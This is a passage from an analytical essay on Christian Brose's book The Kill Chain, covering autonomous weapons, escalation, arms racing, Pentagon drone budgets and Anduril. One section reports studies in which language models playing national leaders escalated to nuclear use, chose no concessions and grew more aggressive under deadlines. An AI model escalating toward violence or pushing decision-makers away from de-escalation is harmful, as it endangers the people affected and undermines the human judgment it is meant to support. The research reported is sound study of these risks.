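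Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Bode et al. (2023) argue that the different approaches of China, Russia and the United States make agreement there difficult, and that a group of willing states could lead a process outside the convention, as others did for earlier weapons bans. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that no treaty yet deals specifically with these weapons. Any text from the convention's review conference, due in November 2026, would bind only the states that accept it. The effect of a ban would also depend on how it defined the weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China called an autonomous weapon "unacceptable" only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started, a definition that would not cover almost any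 weapon a military would want to buy.

Brose thinks existing law is enough, so his argument leaves little need for a new treaty. He also told Clark that he expects Beijing to be "a lot more willing to delegate these types of decisions to autonomous ...". If he is right, a treaty that China signed and ignored would leave American forces worse off. The weakness of this argument is that outsiders cannot easily check his prediction or compliance with such a treaty, because a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not.

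### Escalation

An autonomous weapon can obey the law and still make a war worse. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, explored this danger through a wargame. Players acted out a future crisis in East Asia in which the American-led side and its opponents both used AI and autonomous systems widely. They could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and they changed the settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which actions made the conflict more violent without anyone intending it. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking a crewed force kills people.

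One game shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. A real case points the other way. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, it might have killed 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A government can more easily choose not to retaliate for a lost machine than for a lost crew. But Trump had hours to think about it. Petraeus and his co-author worry about autonomous defenses that answer an autonomous attack within minutes, before any leader has heard of either. White makes a related complaint about Brose's book, that large-scale remote warfare "may occur long before politics can catch up".

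Franz-Stefan Gady, an Austrian military analyst, worries more about the speed of the whole campaign than about any one weapon. In *Is the U.S. Ready for War With China?*, he imagines the United States answering an invasion of Taiwan with more than 33,000 precision weapons against over 8,500 locations, while cyberattacks wreck China's military networks. The campaign succeeds, which creates a nuclear risk. China's leaders see their forces failing, cannot get reliable reports, and may fire a nuclear weapon over open water, while they still have one, to make the Americans stop. Washington then has to guess whether more are coming. China's DF-26 missile adds to the danger because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a strike on its launchers could look like an attempt to disarm China's nuclear force.

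Gady is criticizing American doctrine, and he and Brose agree on a good deal. The publisher's summary of Gady's *How the United States Would Fight China* describes a long war of attrition and a military that has put advanced technology ahead of mass. Brose made similar points when speaking to Schneider in *Serious or Not*. They disagree about what speed is for. Brose told Clark that autonomous systems could create so many dilemmas for an adversary that it "fractures their ability to make decisions". Gady most fears a nuclear-armed government in that state.

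Brose's more modest goal gives him a reply. If the United States only has to stop an invasion, it can sink the ships in the strait, leave Beijing's command posts and missile forces alone, and program those limits into its machines. This would reduce the risk, but the United States would also give up some of the targets that the players in Clark's games prized. Brose would have to say which campaign he wants, and he did not do so in his discussions of the book.

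The closest anyone came to asking him about this was at Brookings, where Frank Rose, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control, asked about relying more on nuclear weapons, especially to keep the promise to protect allies. Some politicians at the time wanted the United States to rule out using nuclear weapons first. Brose rejected a greater reliance on them but said the country could not neglect its nuclear forces while China and Russia were modernizing theirs. His answer to Rose's question was reasonable, but it did not address the possibility that a successful conventional campaign would drive China to use nuclear weapons.

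### Racing

Brose calls the contest with China "a different kind of arms race". Sakata explains that Brose means competition in AI, hypersonic weapons, quantum technology, gene editing and other fields that also benefit civilian society. Brose wants the United States to compete harder in it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which is about AI in general and not Brose's book, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside warn that competition can lead each side to deploy systems it knows to be unsafe, even though both would be better off if neither did. They add that automated retaliation can then turn an accident into a war.

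If the faster kill chain wins, both sides are under pressure to cut human review. A review that takes ten minutes gives a moving ship ten minutes to get away. An American commander therefore gets more shots by dropping the review, whether or not China keeps its own, and a Chinese commander can reason the same way. The same argument applies to testing, since a year of testing delays a weapon by a year. Once both sides have made these cuts, they have less control and neither is faster than the other.

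Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that a government that sends machines to fight loses fewer of its own soldiers and so faces less opposition at home. This may make it more willing to start small wars, which can grow into large ones. They stress that this risk does not depend on any future superhuman AI.

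The fear of falling behind is easy to find in Washington. A RAND study for the Air Force records the worry that American self-restraint could become a disadvantage, and Senator Rounds's remarks about China's pace express the same fear. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that President Trump told the Pentagon in June 2026 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A year earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. He cited efficiency, so the cut is weak evidence of a race, but it leaves fewer people to carry out the testing that Brose's case depends on.

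The evidence about China is thinner. Brose infers from Beijing's distrust of its own people that it will delegate more to machines. But he and Clark agreed in the same conversation that China's military is run from the top and distrusts its lower ranks. A leadership that won't let a colonel improvise might also be slow to let a drone do so. If American planners are wrong about this, they will be racing to match a rival that is delegating less to machines than they assume.

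Brose could answer that no commander wants a weapon that attacks his own side or fails under jamming, so militaries will keep much of the testing out of self-interest. But self-interest gives them less reason to test for harm to civilians or for escalation. His better answer is that AI can save time elsewhere in the chain. If software cuts an hour of sorting images to a minute, a commander can take ten minutes to decide and still act much sooner than before. But once an opponent has the same software and stops taking ten minutes to decide, the commander can't take them without falling behind.

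Whether a machine needs human approval to attack may depend on a setting. In April 2026 Brose told the Hoover Institution (2026) that Anduril's robotic fighter can identify targets and attack them "if directed by human beings", and that the technology would also permit a fully autonomous weapon. A government that owns such an aircraft can keep a policy of requiring human approval for years and drop it in the first week of a war.

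### AI advice in a crisis

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, published an experiment in February 2026 in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed its opponent and chose from a ladder of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 was generally restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

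An earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) found a similar tendency with older models and a different design. In each run, the same language model controlled all eight simulated countries, which dealt with one another over 14 turns. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few runs they used nuclear weapons.

These results apply to the second step of the kill chain, where a commander short of time may ask a language model to read the reports and suggest what to do. They have little to do with the drones in Brose's force, whose software recognizes a ship, steers toward it and checks whether it fits the target description, but does not weigh a concession against a nuclear strike. If the language model rarely proposes backing down, the commander may not consider it, yet his decision will still satisfy any rule requiring human control. Payne's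 finding about deadlines is the most worrying for Brose, because his whole argument is about deciding faster.

Newer models have replaced all three models that Payne tested, so his percentages may not carry over, and his games put no real cities at risk. By Brose's standard, the important figure would be how often people use nuclear weapons in the same games, but Payne's experiment had no human players. A military that wants advice from a model could run that comparison cheaply before relying on one.

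### Current policy

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that most autonomous weapons pass a review by senior officials. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Small Wars Journal reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee backed an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the 2023 version into law. The House committee's bill is less specific, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the path to final passage uncertain. Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon, asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance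 of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In November 2024 Joe Biden, then president, and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement does not cover the conventional weapons in Brose's force.

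## How much did the book change the Pentagon and Anduril?

Senior Air Force leaders cited and recommended *The Kill Chain*, and by 2026 the Pentagon was asking Congress for about as large a share of its budget for drones as Brose had wanted to set aside for new solutions. But the Pentagon had other reasons to want drones, including some that predated the book and some that were more persuasive, such as the war in Ukraine. Brose's influence is easier to see at Anduril, where his job was to set strategy.

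### Who read it

In August 2020, four months after the book came out, General Charles Q. Brown became chief of staff of the Air Force and issued *Accelerate Change or Lose*, a short paper warning that the service could lose a major war unless it changed faster. A footnote lists *The Kill Chain* as one of three recent examples of similar warnings, along with an article by Jim Inhofe and Jack Reed, the senators who then led the Armed Services Committee, and an essay by Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official.

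Much of the paper resembles Brose's argument. Brown wants less argument about platforms and more about what a mission requires. He also wants to end programs that will arrive too late, and he writes that wargames suggest "mission failure" if the Air Force adapts too slowly. But Brown wants the Air Force to control the air and remain the most dominant in the world, while Brose would settle for denying China that control. The footnote shows that Brown or his staff knew the book, but not that it changed his mind, since he cites it beside two other works that make the same point.

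JoAnne Bass, then the Air Force's top enlisted leader, put *The Kill Chain* first on her reading list. Brown's list, which Air & Space Forces Magazine printed alongside hers, leaves it out. Elsewhere in the military, the clearest signs of attention to the book are reviews in professional journals, such as Cook's in the *Naval War College Review* and Sukman's critical one in *Joint Force Quarterly*.

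### Programs that resemble the book

Joint all-domain command and control is the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. A Navy ship could fire at a target that an Air Force drone had found, which is close to what Brose means by a battle network. The Air Force held its first large demonstration of the plan in December 2019, before the book came out. In May 2020 Brose told the Brookings audience that the plan was already the Pentagon's "reigning priority". He expected it to clash with the way the Pentagon is organized, because regional commanders fight the wars but the separate services decide what to buy.

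Progress has been slow. The secretary of defense approved a strategy in 2021, the Pentagon requested about $1.4 billion for the plan in fiscal 2024, and in February 2024 it announced a first usable version. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding the investments or measuring progress. In October 2026 Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, was still asking for every sensor to serve every weapon, without barriers between the services, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*. Luckey has a commercial reason to call the job unfinished because he sells software for this purpose, but the auditors have no such interest.

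Replicator was closer to Brose's call for expendable systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon unveiled it on August 28, 2023, and aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. Officials put the cost at about $500 million a year, or 0.06 percent of the defense budget, though Inkstick quotes the research service as observing that the public could learn little about the potential total. By the deadline, the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds of drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes the shortfall to the lack of a permanent home and steady funding. Mara Karlin had described the funding problem to Brose at Brookings three years before Replicator began, saying that special funds for new ideas are a nice thought but that each usually ends up as "a really, really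 small pot". The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and handed its work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

The Air Force's drone wingmen have done better. These uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, fly alongside crewed fighters. The idea predates the book, since an experimental drone of this kind, the Valkyrie, first flew in March 2019. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first models, and it planned to spend about $8.9 billion on the program over five years. In July 2026 Anduril's aircraft, the YFQ-44A, completed the program's first live-fire test, using a missile without a warhead against a simulated target. Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, quotes the Air Force's chief of staff, Ken Wilsbach, calling for "affordable mass". These aircraft are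 only fairly affordable. Frank Kendall, who started the program as Air Force secretary, expected each one to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35, which is too much for a commander to lose hundreds of them.

### The drone budget and Brose's 5 percent

In April 2026 the Pentagon announced what it called the largest investment in drones in American history. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives two sums for fiscal 2027. The first is $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics under attack. The second is $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the wingmen. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the department's whole request at $1.45 trillion. (The better-known figure of $1.5 trillion includes defense work by other agencies.)

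| Money | Amount | Share of that year's total |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 request | $13.4 billion | about 1.3% |
| Autonomy, drones and logistics, fiscal 2027 request | $53.6 billion | 3.7% |
| The same, plus munitions, counter-drone and advanced systems | $74.6 billion | 5.1% |
| Brose's 5 percent, applied to the fiscal 2027 request | $72.5 billion | 5% |
| Drones and counter-drone systems, Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

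The wider of the two requests almost exactly matches Brose's 5 percent, but this is largely a coincidence. Brose would have let old and new systems compete for the money, while the Pentagon's request reserves it for certain kinds of technology.

The headline increase is also misleading. DAWG's funding would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes as possibly the largest one-year rise for any defense office. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covers all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so it includes work that other offices were already doing. The rise from $13.4 billion to $53.6 billion is a fairer measure, and a fourfold increase in one year would still be remarkable.

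DAWG's methods resemble Brose's proposals more closely than its budget does. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that DAWG's staff were testing different companies' systems and giving the companies live feedback. At the same briefing, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said the aim was to develop new capabilities within weeks rather than to choose one design and "procure it forever", DefenseScoop reports. The yearly contests Brose proposes would work in much the same way.

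Most of this money has not arrived and may never arrive. The administration put it in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. DAWG's director told the Senate in March that the group was relying on funds from an earlier reconciliation package (Marks, 2026). But by November 19 Republicans had given up hope of passing the new one, according to *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026).

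The regular budget has much less money for drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its draft bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG. Drone wingmen and cheap missiles come under other headings. The committee also moved $5.7 billion for the F-35, nearly twice what it added for DAWG, from the one-time package into the regular budget. That money includes funding for 25 more aircraft. The committee would spend $1.9 billion on new and mostly low-cost munitions, and $40.6 billion on contracts for nine established ones such as the Tomahawk and the Patriot.

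The committee had a good argument for distrusting one-time money. In the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous package almost a year after Congress passed it, and that companies will not invest in new factories without steady orders. Brose had made the same point about steady orders at Brookings. He also complained there that the Pentagon let every service fund its own programs first, so Pentagon leaders ended up fighting over "table scraps" for the most important things. Funding the drones through an extra bill that might not pass has had much the same result.

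Congress had not settled even the smaller sums by early December. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Quote of the Day* on December 4 that lawmakers were still negotiating a stopgap to keep the government open after December 11. Stopgaps normally hold programs at the previous year's level, which for DAWG is $225.9 million, or about 0.02 percent of the budget.

### Did the book cause any of it?

The Pentagon had most of the book's ideas before Brose wrote it. The 2018 National Defense Strategy made competition with China and Russia the military's main concern and promised broad investment in autonomy and AI. Robert Work had promoted teams of people and machines from 2014 on as deputy secretary of defense. Brown credits the 2018 strategy and the independent commission that reviewed it before he mentions Brose in a footnote. Brose was also running the staff of McCain's committee when the strategy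 came out, so some of the same people shaped both the book and the policies.

Brose has never claimed to have invented the book's ideas. At Brookings he said it was "shocking" how consistent the Pentagon had been since the early 1990s, when it began to talk about network-centric warfare, the idea that linked forces beat unlinked ones. He believed officials had thought about the problem correctly but had not created incentives to act. Karlin added that the Pentagon had been issuing strategies about it since 2012. She hoped the book would reach people who had not spent ten years in meetings on the subject, which suggests that people who had were already familiar with its ideas.

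The timing also suggests other causes. If the book had caused the increase, some of it should have appeared in the 2021 and 2022 budgets. The big requests came in 2025 and 2026, after the war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do. When DefenseScoop asked Whitney about the need for them, he pointed to Ukraine. The Senate Appropriations Committee cited American operations in 2026, which had exposed low stocks of munitions. China's build-up explains why Replicator was designed with the Pacific in mind, as Breaking Defense (2026) notes. Pentagon officials were following that build-up long before Brose described it to the public.

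Brose's more distinctive proposals are a better test of the book's influence, and most have not been adopted. The Pentagon does not hold the yearly 5 percent contest he proposed, and its leaders still talk about dominance. Brose told the Brookings audience that he wanted to merge the committees that authorize defense spending with those that appropriate it, but in December 2026 Congress was still working on separate defense policy and spending bills. Earmarks are a partial exception. Congress restored them in 2021 and, as Brose had suggested, required public disclosure of who had asked for what, but they mostly fund local projects. He had hoped they would fund something like the Predator drone, which by his account began as an earmark because the Air Force did not want unmanned aircraft.

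The book probably did more to spread alarm about losing a war with China than to shape the response. It gave people outside the Pentagon a vivid account of an American defeat, and by 2024 Hegseth was repeating the claim that the US loses its wargames against China on a podcast. The alarm may have made it easier for later officials to ask for money for drones, but the evidence does not show how much easier.

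### Brose's work at Anduril

Brose joined Anduril in 2018 as head of strategy, and by June 2026 he was its president and chief strategy officer. When he joined, the company, founded in 2017, was already developing Lattice, the software at the center of its business. Lattice combines data from many sensors into one picture and lets one person direct several machines. Its first major use was on surveillance towers along the Mexican border. Anduril may therefore have influenced the book's ideas about battle networks as much as the book influenced Anduril.

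The weapons came later and follow the book closely. Anduril bought a maker of small drones in 2021, a maker of uncrewed submarines in 2022, and in 2023 Blue Force Technologies, which had designed the jet that became the YFQ-44A. Stassis reports that the first YFQ-44A built in Ohio came off the line at a new $1 billion plant on July 27, 2026, four months after production began there.

Anduril's cheap missiles match the book most closely. In May 2026 the company made a deal to supply the Army with thousands of Barracuda-500M cruise missiles. Brose says workers with little training and simple tools can assemble Anduril's weapons, much as Americans did in the Second World War. "It was Rosie the Riveter," he told an audience in June, not "Martha, the master welder, who took 14 years" to learn every craft. He thinks this approach could raise output 10 or 20 times, according to Stassis. But his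 company sells the weapons, and the new plant has not been open long enough to test his forecast. Anduril also means to sell more expensive weapons. In July an Army official named it as a possible supplier of hypersonic weapons, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Official Names Anduril As Potential Hypersonic Supplier* (2026).

Anduril's military business grew quickly, according to the military's own announcements. In January 2022 Special Operations Command gave the company a counter-drone contract worth up to $968 million over ten years. In March 2025 the Marine Corps gave it another counter-drone contract, worth up to $642 million. In March 2026 the Army announced an agreement that lets it buy up to $20 billion of Anduril's products over ten years and replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements. The government may spend much less than these maximums. Investors valued Anduril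 at $1.9 billion in mid-2020, soon after the book appeared, and at $30.5 billion in June 2025.

Brose's strategy may have helped to produce this growth, but Anduril also had wealthy backers, a famous founder and, after 2022, a war that drew attention to its products. The book was one influence among several at both Anduril and the Pentagon, but at Anduril Brose could put its ideas into practice.

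### The conflict of interest

Reviewers noticed that Anduril stood to gain from the spending Brose proposed. PopMatters called him "not a neutral observer" because he recommended massive investment in new technology while working for a company that sells it, but its reviewer still thought his warning worth heeding. Brose did not hide his job at Anduril. Brookings listed him for an event as a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, but the moderator mentioned Anduril when introducing him, wrongly calling him its chief executive.

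Brose's conflict of interest matters more for his remedy than for his diagnosis. He was worried about China's missiles while he still worked for the Senate, and people without a commercial interest agree with him. Karlin told him at Brookings that his diagnosis was "largely right". Frank Rose accepted that the United States had lost its conventional superiority over China.

Brose's remedy is harder to separate from his job at Anduril. The best record of what his committee wanted before he left is *Restoring American Power*, a paper McCain published in January 2017. It proposed unmanned systems and 300 cheap light-attack aircraft, but also a much larger budget and more ships and fighters of the existing kinds. Brose published his plan for a mostly autonomous force in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, after joining Anduril. He may have learned more by then, or joined the company because he already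 believed in what it was building. But Ochmanek, who had no such job, drew a more conventional remedy from the same wargames.

Some of Brose's advice would help any defense start-up. He told the Brookings audience that engineers and investors had left the field because it was a bad investment, and that they would need better than the "2 percent margins" Washington tried to hold the industry to. The largest contractors usually report operating margins nearer 10 percent. Still, he was right that few start-ups had grown large on military contracts. The old contractors have interests too, and they lobby for the carriers and fighters he wants fewer of. They also have more allies in Congress.

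In *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that venture capital is changing what militaries regard as normal. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to grow enormously, so they prize speed, disruption and scale. She warns that as they move into defense, these values can crowd out the caution that decisions about killing require. Brose expressed the attitude she describes in June 2026, when he complained that the United States worries too much about perfect technology and treats failure as unacceptable. Tolerating failure is sensible when building a cheap missile, since engineers learn from the ones that crash, but it is more dangerous in the software that picks the target, because a mistake may kill a ferry full of passengers.

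Her argument would hold even if Brose were sincere, and the most serious conflict of interest at Anduril now involves Luckey. In October 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons and battlefields, which Terrill reports Luckey is leading with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich. Brose wrote his book as a private citizen, and officials could ignore it. But Luckey is advising the Pentagon from inside on what it will need, while his company, like Musk's SpaceX, competes to supply it.
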